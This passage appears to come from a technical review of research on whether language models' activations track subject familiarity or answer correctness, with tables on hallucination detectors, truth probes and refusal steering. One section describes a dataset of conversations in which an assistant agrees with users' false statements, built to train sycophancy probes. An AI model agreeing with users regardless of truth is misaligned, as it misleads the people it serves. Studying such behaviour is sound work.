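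| Confident errors | Median rank of the true answer | In the top 5 | Below the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 6 | 46% | 8% |
| Mistral-7B, PopQA | 42 | 21% | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 5 | 56% | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 16 | 28% | 19% |

Huang and colleagues use TriviaQA to represent common facts and PopQA to represent rare ones. They conclude that when models answer incorrectly, they often retain some knowledge of the fact if it is common, but much less if it is rare. The comparison is approximate because each dataset contains both common and rare facts, and the two ask different kinds of questions.

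A high rank for the true answer's first token is also weak evidence that the model knows the answer. Many names share a first token, so the token may rank highly because it also begins a more familiar name. Even when it ranked second to fifth, it was typically about 100 to 200 times less probable than the model's choice, so sampling again would rarely produce it.

### Do models know which names they know?

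Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, tested whether models can report what they know. They first asked 36 models to describe thousands of people, tools, papers and events. They counted a model as recognising a name if it stated a specific correct fact that was not in the question. A name's NameRank is the share of models that recognised it.

Li and Shi then showed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro pairs of names and asked which one they knew more about. The models could also answer that they knew both equally or knew neither. Li and Shi used each model's answers to rank the names, much as chess ratings rank players from game results.

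Each model's ranking correlated with NameRank at 0.53 to 0.61, and the three rankings correlated with one another at about 0.90. Among names a model knew, its ranking had almost no correlation with how well it had described them earlier (−0.09 to 0.04). Li and Shi conclude that the rankings reflected how famous a name is rather than the models' own knowledge.

That conclusion is too strong, because the scores for the earlier descriptions came from one response per name and depended partly on what the reference answer included, so a correlation near zero could reflect noise. Other results show that the models had some access to their own knowledge. When a pair contained one name that a model had recognised and one that it hadn't, it chose the recognised name 63 to 74% of the time and the other only 9 to 14%. When the unrecognised name was the more famous of the two, the models still chose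 it in at most 9% of cases and more often declined to choose. A model choosing by fame alone would have picked the more famous name, though there were only 14 to 69 such pairs per model.

The models were also good at rejecting invented names. In 684 pairs of one invented and one known name, they preferred the invented name only once. Models did much worse in Jung and Gonen's tests, where several described things that don't exist, but choosing between two names is easier than answering a question that assumes an invented thing is real.

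Refusals give a more direct view of popularity. Li and Shi asked the 36 models about 258 news events from 2021 to 2023 and told them to reply "unknown" if they didn't recognise one. They divided the events into ten groups by Wikipedia page views in the first year:

| Events | Typical page views | Recognised | Refused | Answered without recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least viewed tenth | 2,415 | 61% | 12% | 27% |
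| Fifth group from the bottom | 67,583 | 77% | 6% | 17% |
| Most viewed tenth | 3.3 million | 95% | 1% | 4% |

Models refused more often as events became more obscure, but even for the least viewed events, they refused in fewer than a third of the cases where they failed to show recognition. The remaining failures included both hallucinations and vague answers that repeated the question. These figures are averages across models, some of which refused often while others never did.

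### When does popularity add information?

Ni and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict whether an answer was right from the model's confidence, with and without popularity. These are the shares of answers it sorted correctly, averaged over the three kinds of fact:

| Information used | Sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Token probability alone | 77.1% |
| With subject popularity | 77.9% |
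| With answer popularity | 78.7% |
| With co-occurrence of subject and answer | 82.6% |
| With all three | 83.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, popularity reduced the ECE from 0.356 to 0.050. But a network that used confidence alone reached 0.052, so most of the reduction came from adjusting the confidence scores to match past accuracy. Co-occurrence did improve the ranking of answers, raising the AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877.

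But the co-occurrence count works partly as a fact check. For films, the median number of Wikipedia pages that mention both the film and the model's answer was between 9 and 24 when the answer was right, and between 0 and 2 when it was wrong. If no page mentions a film together with the director the model named, the answer is probably wrong, however famous the film is. A system that can run this check could often look up the director instead. For basketball players, even correct pairs rarely appear together on more than a few pages, and the count alone did worse than the model's confidence (62.0% against 68.7%).

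Asking the model to estimate all three kinds of popularity needs no outside corpus, but it raised the share sorted correctly only to 79.0%. When Ni and colleagues trained the network on one kind of fact and tested it on another, co-occurrence also helped less, raising the AUROC from 0.828 to 0.845.

Subject popularity, the only one of the three measures available before the model answers, therefore added less than a point within a single kind of fact. It may help more when one confidence threshold must cover many kinds of question. Huang and colleagues found that confident answers from post-trained models were wrong two to three times as often on PopQA as on TriviaQA. If rarity explains much of that difference, a system should require higher confidence before answering, or search for the answer, when the subject is obscure.

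## Do a model's activations track familiarity or correctness?

A model's activations show clearly whether a name is familiar, but much less clearly whether the model's answer is correct. Familiarity and correctness tend to occur together, because models answer more questions correctly about subjects that appear often in their training text. A detector that uses activations to find wrong answers can therefore appear to work when it is mostly detecting obscure subjects, and it will then miss errors about famous ones.

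### A detector that uses only popularity

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about popular subjects and 100 about rare ones, and gets 90 and 20 of them right. A detector ignores the answers and simply gives every popular subject a high score and every rare subject a low one. To find its AUROC, we compare each of the 110 correct answers with each of the 90 wrong ones, which makes 9,900 pairs:

- In 7,200 pairs (90 × 80), the correct answer is about a popular subject and the wrong one about a rare subject, so the detector ranks them properly.
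- In 200 pairs (20 × 10), it is the other way round, and the detector ranks them wrongly.
- In the other 2,500 pairs, both subjects are popular or both are rare. These are ties, and each counts as half.

The AUROC is (7,200 + 1,250) / 9,900, or 0.85. Among popular subjects alone, or among rare subjects alone, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

A truth probe that scored 0.85 on these questions would look like a good error detector, but it might only be tracking how familiar the model is with each subject. Researchers can check this by testing the probe on subjects of similar popularity, or on several answers to the same question.

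### Directions for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found parts of a model's activations that mark a name as known or unknown. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Many of these directions correspond to a concept that people can name. Ferrando and colleagues searched for the right ones in three steps:

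1. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest.
2. For each direction, they calculated the share of known names and the share of unknown names on which it was active. A direction active on 80% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.75.
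3. They took each direction's lowest score across the four types of name and chose the direction for which this was highest, so that it would work for all four.

The best directions were in the middle layers. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the "known" direction was active on Michael Jordan and the film *12 Angry Men*, and the "unknown" direction was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

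To test whether these directions affect behaviour, they added a multiple of one to the activations at the name and the tokens that end the question:

new vector = old vector + α · *d*

Here *d* is the direction and α sets the strength. They gave the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. It refused almost all of them when they added the "unknown" direction, and refused slightly less often than usual when they added the "known" direction. For example, the unmodified model declined to answer a question about a made-up player called Wilson Brown, but it invented an answer with the "known" direction added. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

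The added vectors were about twice as long as the model's normal activations, so these tests show the effects of a strong intervention. Ferrando and colleagues found better evidence that the model normally uses these directions. When they changed the model's parameters so that no layer could write along the "unknown" direction, refusals fell sharply.

The directions also affect recall. Later layers normally extract the answer by attending to the name, and adding the "unknown" direction reduced this attention.

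These directions concern the name as a whole, not the answer, so Ferrando and colleagues looked separately for a direction whose activation differs between right and wrong answers. In an older Gemma chat model, the best one separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73. It is also active on text about undisclosed or unexplained things, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. They required the direction to work for each type of name, but they didn't match right and wrong answers for popularity, so familiarity may account for some of this separation.

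### Famous names and wrong facts

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, compared recognition with accuracy in four Polish models of the Bielik family. The test covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each category. Each prompt asked in Polish who or what the name was and requested a one-sentence answer. Brzezinka recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model answered.

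One measure was how concentrated the activity was among the neurons in an MLP layer:

concentration = Σ *p*ᵢ², where *p*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ² / Σ *a*ⱼ²

Here *a*ᵢ is the activation of neuron *i*. The concentration would be 1 if only one neuron were active and 0.001 if 1,000 neurons were equally active. Brzezinka also calculated the entropy of the shares *p*ᵢ and trained a linear probe for comparison.

The better of the two simple measures separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in every category and at every model size. Taking the best layer inflates such scores, but when Brzezinka repeated the whole search for athletes with shuffled labels, the result rarely exceeded 0.72. The table compares recognition of athletes with the number of famous athletes for whom all five sampled answers were correct:

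| Model | Famous or invented, simple measure | Famous or invented, probe | Fully correct, strict marking | Fully correct, lenient marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 0.98 | 1.00 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.96 | 0.99 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.97 | 1.00 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model's activations distinguish famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, yet the model can't reliably describe any of the famous ones without an error. A common mistake was to identify the athlete correctly but add a title they never won. The strict marking somewhat exaggerates the problem, because it could fail answers cut off by the length limit. Every model scored close to the maximum on recognition, so the test can't show whether recognition also improves with model size.

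Invented names might stand out because they are odd strings, so comparing famous and obscure real athletes is more informative. The simple measures separated the two groups with scores of 0.97 to 1.00. They also separated obscure athletes from invented ones with scores of 0.70 to 0.82, although the models presumably knew little about either. Some of the difference between famous and invented athletes may therefore come from the wording of the names.

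Among the famous athletes, who are all familiar, it was much harder to tell which ones the model would describe correctly. The best result was an AUROC of 0.93 for a probe on the 11B model, but the smaller group had only nine athletes. In the 1.5B model's most balanced test, the probe scored 0.58, lower than a probe trained on shuffled labels (0.68).

Brzezinka found that another method, semantic entropy, did better on correctness. It samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how much they vary. In the three larger models, it scored 0.78 to 0.87 at separating right answers from wrong ones. But this test covered all 126 athletes, including the obscure and invented ones, so familiarity could have raised the scores, and they aren't comparable with those from the tests on famous athletes alone.

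### Recognition without refusal

The Bielik models almost never used the information in their activations to refuse or hedge. Of 2,520 answers about athletes, two were refusals, both from the 11B model, and one was hedged. The request for a single sentence may have discouraged refusals, but given the same prompts, Google's Gemma-4-12B refused all five times it was asked about 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the invented ones and 7 of the famous ones.

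A follow-up study by Brzezinka (2026), *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, steered Gemma-4-12B along a direction from unfamiliar to familiar names. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering towards "familiar" lowered refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies instead. Random directions of the same length never caused a refusal and garbled much of the text.

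Refusals also depended on the type of entity and the model. On a larger set of names, Gemma-4-12B refused to answer 52 to 64% of the time for real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time for cities. The largest Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM models in the study never refused, so a familiarity signal leads to refusals only if a model's training has connected the two.

The larger set contained 1,200 real Polish names, spread evenly over ten levels of Wikipedia page views. A probe's familiarity score had a rank correlation of 0.57 with page views in Bielik-11B, but only about 0.1 in Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-14B, which had no special training on Polish. The correlation was 0.19 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.36 in a version trained further on Polish text. These differences support the idea that the score reflects the text a model was trained on. Training the probe on popular and invented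 names ties its score to popularity, but that was equally true for every model.

For Bielik-11B and Qwen3-14B, the familiarity score helped predict wrong answers even after Brzezinka allowed for page views and the type of name (p = 0.013 and p < 0.001). This could mean that activations contain some information about correctness. But activations probably measure familiarity better than page views do, because page views match training counts poorly for obscure subjects, and that could also explain the result.

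Brzezinka also writes that a familiarity probe is better than page views for deciding when Bielik should answer. But the probe scores 0.662 and page views score 0.606, which would favour page views if lower is better here, as it is elsewhere in the paper.

### Two kinds of hallucination

If activations mostly reflect familiarity, detectors that use them should often miss wrong answers about familiar subjects. Cheang and colleagues tested this by separating associated hallucinations, which come from a learned link to the subject, from unassociated ones, which don't.

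They asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B for the father, mother, spouse or date of birth of people in Wikidata. For each wrong answer, they ran the question again with the later tokens unable to attend to the person's name. They then measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token had changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(*P*, *Q*) = H((*P* + *Q*)/2) − ½H(*P*) − ½H(*Q*)

*P* and *Q* are the probabilities before and after masking, and H is entropy. The divergence is zero if masking the name doesn't change the probabilities. An error counted as an associated hallucination if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as an unassociated one otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B produced 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated hallucinations.

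The mix depended strongly on how popular the subject was, measured by monthly page views:

| LLaMA-3-8B | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 5% | 52% |
| Associated hallucinations | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 94% | 34% |

Most errors were unassociated, even on the most popular subjects. Associated hallucinations made up 29% of the errors on those subjects and about 1% on the least popular ones.

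Next, Cheang and colleagues tested how well several detectors could separate each kind of hallucination from correct answers. The first three rows are probes trained on different parts of the model's internal computations:

| AUROC for LLaMA-3-8B | Unassociated | Associated |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
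| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views contain no information about the answer, yet they detected unassociated hallucinations nearly as well as the best probe. They were no better than guessing at detecting associated hallucinations. The probe did better, at 0.69, so the activations contain some information beyond popularity, but far too little to rely on.

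An overall score would hide this weakness because unassociated hallucinations were 84% of LLaMA-3-8B's errors. If the scores in the table applied to that natural mix of errors, the last-token probe would have an AUROC of about 0.89, and page views alone would reach about 0.81.

*The Detectability Gap* (2026) provides some evidence against this account. It tested whether subject popularity explains which hallucinations on PopQA are hard to detect, and found an AUROC of 0.41, slightly worse than chance. If hard-to-detect errors were mainly about popular subjects, it should have been well above 0.5. However, this was a single correlational test, and the paper defines hard cases differently, as errors that a model consistently repeats.

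### Are the labels circular?

Cheang and colleagues defined their labels partly by the mechanism they were testing. They called an error "associated" only if it depended on the subject more than the average correct answer did, so any detector that measures this dependence is bound to confuse these errors with correct answers. The cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary, because a wrong answer can depend heavily on the subject and still fall just below it.

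The labels didn't guarantee that the probes would fail, however. A probe can use any information in the activations it receives, so if those activations had contained a separate sign of falsehood, the probe could have scored well on associated hallucinations too. The probes had 2,000 training examples for each test, and more might have helped.

Cheang and colleagues also made several checks that don't use the masking result directly:

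- **Damaging other parts of the computation.** Corrupting the subject's activations changed the output about as much for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, and much less for unassociated ones. This is only partly independent, since the damage reaches the last token through the same attention that the masking test blocks.
- **Strength of the subject's activations.** Their average length was almost the same for associated hallucinations and correct answers. For unassociated hallucinations, it was about 5% lower in the middle layers.
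- **Clustering at the last token.** On a scale from −1 to 1, the separation from correct answers was 0.40 for unassociated hallucinations and 0.00 for associated ones. This measure takes in all the activations at once, so it can overlook a small difference that a probe would find.
- **Page views.** These come from outside the model, which makes them the best check of the four. If the masking test had sorted errors arbitrarily, the two kinds would not differ so much in popularity.

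Together, the checks make it likely that the model produces the two groups in different ways. They are weaker evidence that the activations contain no information about correctness, and the probe's score of 0.69 contradicts that claim.

### Training a model to refuse

The same division limits attempts to train models to decline questions they would get wrong. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations, with refusals as the new answers. They added 1,000 questions that the model had answered correctly and kept those answers. They then repeated the experiment with associated hallucinations and tested both models on new questions:

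| Share refused | Trained on unassociated | Trained on associated |
|---|---|---|
| Unassociated hallucinations | 82% | 23.5% |
| Associated hallucinations | 28% | 33% |

The first model also refused 29.5% of the questions it would otherwise have answered correctly, slightly more than the share it refused of those that led to associated hallucinations. It had learned to decline when a subject seemed unfamiliar, which did not protect against errors about familiar subjects.

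### What a probe uses when the subject is obscure

A probe that reads activations at the answer can use information from the question, the answer or both. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) separated these sources by blocking attention to the question's key words in 12 models. They called a case question-anchored if this changed the probe's prediction and answer-anchored if it didn't.

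Question-anchored cases tended to involve popular subjects and correct answers, while answer-anchored cases more often involved little-known subjects. When Luo and colleagues gave the model only its own answer, without the question, the probe's output hardly changed for answer-anchored cases, so it couldn't have depended on a comparison between the answer and a stored fact about the subject. As with Brenda Johnston and Portland, the output may reflect only how plausible the answer looks.

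Some of the link with popularity may come from the sorting rule. Blocking the subject could make every question look like one about an unknown person, so that the probe classifies every answer as incorrect. Its prediction would then change only for answers it had previously classified as correct, which are more often correct and more often about popular subjects. Luo and colleagues partly address this objection with a second experiment, in which they used only correct answers and replaced the subject's tokens with those from another question. The probe's prediction changed significantly more often in question-anchored cases than in answer-anchored ones.

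Luo and colleagues built detectors with separate probes for the two kinds of case and improved AUROC by up to 10%. They could also predict from the activations which kind a case was. A single probe trained on all answers may therefore perform worse on rare subjects than a separate probe would, because the useful clues are different there.

### The case for correctness

Aiersilan (2026) reports in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* that correctness itself is easy to read from activations. Linear probes had AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000 on four datasets, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that were compressed to run on a home computer.

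Most of these datasets pair a true and a false answer to the same question, which controls for the subject's popularity. A detector that used only the subject would score 0.5, so the probes must have used something else. But the datasets supply the answers, so the results don't show that a probe can detect a model's own mistakes, which are the answers to which the model gave the highest probability. One dataset also gives the model a passage containing the facts, so the probe may detect a conflict with the passage instead of with the model's memory.

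The highest scores, AUROCs of 0.998 to 1.000, are the least informative because they come from a dataset with 400 items about only 78 facts, such as the capital of France. The same fact can therefore appear in both the training and test data, and most of the facts are very common. Aiersilan did not compare popular and rare subjects or test a probe on a dataset it hadn't been trained on.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, did use the models' own answers. They found that probes work best at the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. These are their AUROCs on TriviaQA:

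| Where the probe reads the activations | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| End of the response | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| The answer itself | 0.85 | 0.83 |

A probe applied at the end of the question can't examine the answer, because the model hasn't written anything yet. It still achieves about three-quarters of the best probe's advantage over guessing for Mistral and about four-fifths for Llama. It can use the familiarity of the subject, the difficulty of the question and whatever the model has already retrieved. These tests didn't control for popularity, so much of the probe's success could come from recognising which questions the model can answer.

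A later experiment in the same paper is much harder to explain by popularity. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to pick the one with the highest estimated chance of being correct. All 30 answers concern the same subject, so the subject's popularity can't make one score higher than another. The answers picked this way were more accurate overall than the model's usual answers. On questions that the model usually got wrong but sometimes got right, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some cases. Part of that gain is expected, because the usual answer is nearly always wrong on questions selected this way.

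This is the best evidence that activations contain information about correctness beyond the familiarity of the subject. But the probe may favour answers with a strong learned link to the subject. This would often lead it to the correct answer, but it would wrongly choose Florence over Ravenna as the place where Dante died.

A strong link is most likely to mislead when a model consistently repeats an error, and Orgad and colleagues found such errors hard to recognise. They trained probes to identify questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, and the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67 across four models. It was 0.84 to 0.90 for identifying questions that produced more than ten different answers. Detectors that use only the model's output have a similar weakness. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that common scores such as perplexity and entropy track an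 answer's consistency across prompts better than its correctness.

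## How accurate are truth probes on rare facts?

Truth probes are very accurate on statements about well-known facts and probably much less accurate on rare ones. The evidence for rare facts is mostly indirect, because the main study that includes obscure subjects reports only averages across all its subjects. In these tests, researchers supply the true and false statements, so the probes don't have to catch the errors the model itself would make.

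### Early test sets

Azaria and Mitchell published an influential truth probe in 2023, along with a dataset of true and false statements that many later studies reuse. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes how they built the dataset. The statements cover cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five topics, Azaria and Mitchell took true statements from reliable sources and made false ones by replacing part of a true statement. ChatGPT wrote the scientific statements, and two people checked them.

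These topics lean towards well-known facts. For example, there are only 118 chemical elements, and people have written a great deal about most of them. Some of the statements are harder. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) kept only those that the smaller LLaMA-2-7b-chat judged correctly with a probability above 0.85, to make sure that a large model would know them. This filter is reasonable in a study of lying, but it removes the facts that a test of rare knowledge needs.

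The full set is easy for current models. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained a linear and a non-linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B and also asked the model directly whether each statement was true. All three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96. A model of this size has failed to learn many rare facts, so scores this high suggest that the set contains few of them.

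Even on familiar facts, a probe can learn something narrower than truth. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) cite evidence in *Truth is Universal* that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, which was trained only on affirmative statements, fails on negated ones such as "Dante was not born in Florence". When Haller and colleagues trained new probes on negated statements, the AUROC hardly changed, so the activations still contained information that the original classifier could not use.

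Marks and Tegmark (2023) concluded in *The Geometry of Truth* that sufficiently large models represent the truth of statements linearly. They tested simple facts, such as which country a large city is in, which models can often guess even for obscure places. Merullo and colleagues found that relations became reliably linear only when their subject-object pairs were frequent in the pretraining data, so a linear probe that works on large cities may not work on rare facts.

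Marks and Tegmark also considered whether a probe might detect probable text instead of true text. True statements are usually more probable than false ones. For example, people write "Dante was born in Florence" far more often than "Dante was born in Venice". Their "likely" control consists of texts that make no factual claim and end in a probable or an improbable token. A probe trained on these texts learns to recognise probable endings. If it could also separate true statements from false ones, probability alone might explain the success of truth probes.

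The control doesn't cover every cue that matters for rare facts. A probe could ignore a text's overall probability and still respond to how well two names fit together, such as an American name and an American city. That would help it classify the statement that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, even if the model had no information about where she was born.

### A test with obscure subjects

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built a much larger set of true and false statements and deliberately included obscure subjects. They used Wikidata5M, a part of Wikidata whose entities have Wikipedia pages, and made the statements in four steps:

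1. They chose 37 relations, such as birthplace and record label, for which a subject nearly always has only one correct object. Any other object is then almost certainly false.
2. They sampled subjects from every tenth of the fame ranking, up to 30,000 for each relation, because otherwise most of the subjects would have been ones the models had seen.
3. They dropped facts whose subject and object share a word, since the name would give away the answer.
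4. They wrote one template for each relation and filled it in twice for each subject, once with the true object and once with another subject's object.

In one pair, the true statement is that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army, and the false one is that he served in the United States Marine Corps. The full set has about 1.15 million statements. Wu and Wei used some relations only for testing, so a probe could not succeed just by learning which objects are common for the relations in its training data.

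They trained two kinds of probe on 20 base models. One is an ordinary linear probe on the last token at a single layer. The other, called CC++, reads every layer at every token and uses the highest smoothed score in the text. They measured each probe's error as 1 − AUROC, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 0.

With a million labelled statements, the error of the CC++ probe on Qwen2.5 models fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion. In terms of AUROC, that is a rise from 0.82 to 0.944. The seven models lie close to a power law:

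E(*N*) = 0.147 · *N*^(−0.216)

*N* is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling model size multiplies the error by 0.86, so halving the error takes about 25 times as many parameters. The error also fell with size in the four other families, but at different rates. Doubling the size multiplied it by 0.76 for Qwen3.5 and by 0.93 for Ministral-3.

Probes on smaller models also needed more labels. The probe on the 0.5-billion-parameter model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its best performance, while the probe on the 72-billion-parameter model needed about 240. But a shortage of labels is unlikely to explain much of the error that remains after a million labels.

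A natural explanation for the effect of size is that larger models have stored more of the facts. Two further results from Wu and Wei fit this explanation:

- **Mixture-of-experts models.** Their probe errors matched those of dense models with sizes closer to their total number of parameters than to the number active for each token. Li found that the total also predicts recall better.
- **Checkpoints.** For OLMo-3 7B, the error of the last-token probe fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pretraining, and to 0.111 in the finished base model. Later checkpoints have seen each fact more often.

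Neither result isolates the effect of fact storage. Larger or longer-trained models also process language better in general, which could make their activations easier for a probe to use.

Post-training did not make Wu and Wei's probes less accurate. With 100,000 labels, the last-token probe's error on the post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 was between 0.60 and 0.87 times its error on the base models. Huang and colleagues found that post-training made models much more overconfident, so activations may remain useful when output probabilities become misleading. But the two studies used different facts, and Wu and Wei did not test their probes on the models' own confident errors.

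Wu and Wei don't report results by fame decile in the paper or its appendices. The sampling makes a high average harder to reach than it would be on famous subjects alone, but an AUROC of 0.944 could still come from nearly perfect results on famous subjects and poor results on obscure ones, or from similar results on both. Even the least famous tenth of the subjects have Wikipedia pages, so the test also excludes much of the long tail.

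Another of Wu and Wei's datasets comes closest to providing a breakdown. It tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the truth. They asked the smallest post-trained Qwen2.5 model to judge every pair of statements from the truth set and kept the 71,708 pairs (about 12%) for which it accepted the true statement and rejected the false one. They then wrote conversations in which a user makes one of these statements and an assistant agrees, and trained probes to detect agreement with a false statement.

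On this filtered set, the CC++ probe reached an error of 0.05 on the Qwen2.5 models with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, but it did not do so on any of them on the full truth set. According to the fitted power laws, the error at 72 billion parameters is about 0.02 on the filtered set and 0.058 on the full one. We would expect this difference if probes do best on facts that even a small model has stored.

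However, the format of the text also differs between the two sets, and the filter is a poor test of knowledge. A model that answered yes or no at random would pass 25% of the pairs. One pair that passed gives A. Boovaraghamoorthy's party as the All India Anna Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam in one version and the National Socialist German Workers' Party in the other. A model could choose the Indian party without knowing anything about this politician. The filter therefore favours both well-known facts and pairs with an implausible false object.

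### What pairing controls

Each subject has a true and a false statement, as in most of Aiersilan's datasets, so a probe can't use the subject's popularity to tell which statement is true. Both statements also use the same template, so the probe can't rely on the wording of the relation.

Familiarity can still lower a good probe's AUROC, because AUROC also compares statements about different people. Suppose a probe gives true and false statements about a famous person scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and those about an obscure person 0.5 and 0.2. It ranks the true statement first for both people, but the AUROC is only 0.75 because the true statement about the obscure person scores lower than the false one about the famous person. Reporting how often the true statement scores higher than the false one about the same person would separate this problem from a real inability to tell true from false.

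Pairing also leaves clues in the choice of false object. Wu and Wei print three test pairs drawn at random:

| Statement | True object | False object |
|---|---|---|
| Original language of *Kahin Aar Kahin Paar* | Hindi | Korean |
| Given name of Genichi Kawakami | Gen'ichi | Angelo |
| Spouse of Katheryn Elizabeth Hudson | Russell Edward Brand | Mitzi Green |

A model could judge the first two pairs correctly without having seen either subject before, because the film's title is in Hindi and the man's full name contains his given name, with only an apostrophe missing. In the third pair, a guess would favour the right answer even if the model didn't remember that Hudson is better known as Katy Perry, because Mitzi is usually a woman's name and most marriages are between a man and a woman.

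Some false objects can be identified without the subject. Wu and Wei found spelling cues in two of the test relations, given names and subclasses. A classifier that received one statement at a time had an AUROC of 0.85 on given names and 0.61 on subclasses. Wu and Wei kept both relations in the test set, which probably raises the average somewhat.

Across the set, the words alone seem to give a probe only weak cues. At the first layer of the Qwen2.5 models, the last-token probe had an error of 0.40 to 0.48 with 100,000 labels, which is close to guessing. But the first layer can do little to combine the subject with the object, so this result doesn't rule out cues that depend on both, such as an Indian politician paired with a German party.

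The true object also usually appears with the subject in many more documents than the false object does, so a probe could succeed by detecting that the two names are associated, without using the relation. Wu and Wei's data would rarely reveal this, because each false object is taken from another subject and is unlikely to be strongly associated with the one it is paired with.

### Why an average can hide rare facts

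A simple calculation shows how a probe with high overall accuracy can be nearly useless for rare facts. The numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose a probe is right about 95% of statements when the model has stored the relevant fact, and 60% when it hasn't. The 60% is better than guessing because some false objects are implausible. If the model has stored a share *s* of the facts in a test set, the probe's accuracy is:

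accuracy = 0.95 · *s* + 0.60 · (1 − *s*)

| Test set | Facts stored | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly common facts | 90% | 91.5% |
| Mostly rare facts | 15% | 65% |

Both rows use the same probe, and only the mix of facts differs. Someone who measured the probe's accuracy on common facts and then used it on rare ones would expect about one mistake in 12 judgements but get about one in three.

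The same arithmetic applies when the model changes instead of the test set. If a larger model stored 90% of the rare facts instead of 15%, the probe's accuracy on them would rise from 65% to 91.5%, even if the probe were no better at judging either stored or unstored facts. Wu and Wei's power law could partly reflect this effect.

A probe might score only 65% on rare facts even if the model has stored half of them. For example, its accuracy could be 70% on the stored facts and 60% on the rest. A better probe could help only with the stored facts. To distinguish facts that the model lacks from facts that the probe reads badly, researchers would need a separate test of storage, such as the one Calderon and colleagues used.

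### Familiar facts in unfamiliar wording

A statement can be unfamiliar because of its wording as well as its content. Haller and colleagues tested the effect of wording on ten models from four families. They rewrote statements from four datasets in several ways:

- adding typos or stray punctuation
- negating the statement
- changing the word order to imitate Yoda, the character from *Star Wars*
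- translating it into French or Spanish

To measure how unfamiliar the result was, they used perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text hard to predict:

perplexity = exp[−(1/*n*) · Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)]

Here *n* is the number of tokens. If a text has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the geometric mean is 0.25 and the perplexity is 4. For OLMo models, perplexity was closely related to how often the text's n-grams appear in the pretraining corpus.

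Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each rewritten dataset, so the probes could adapt to the new wording. Even so, AUROC generally fell as perplexity rose. This happened in all four datasets, for linear probes, non-linear probes and direct questions to the model. The decline was about as steep on questions the model normally answers correctly, so a correct answer to the original question doesn't guarantee that a probe will work on a reworded version.

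The effect varied with the type of change. Negation barely changed perplexity or the non-linear probe's AUROC. Translation lowered AUROC considerably without measurably raising perplexity, so unfamiliarity as measured by perplexity can't be the whole explanation.

The size of the effect is hard to judge from the paper. Haller and colleagues report what they call standardised slopes, ranging from −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B to −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B. If both variables were standardised, a slope with one predictor could not fall below −1, so these slopes must be on some other scale. The decline for the 70-billion-parameter model may also be steep partly because it started from a higher level. Still, the result suggests that the gains Wu and Wei found for larger models on template sentences may shrink on messier text.

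These results concern the frequency of a wording, not of a fact. Haller and colleagues also compared topics within MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Probes were not more robust on topics with lower perplexity, which the training text presumably covers better. For example, AUROC fell sharply for school-level US history but much less for electrical engineering. This is some evidence against the idea that more training text on a topic makes probes more robust, but a topic's average perplexity also depends on sentence length and technical vocabulary, so it is a poor substitute for counting how often individual facts appear.

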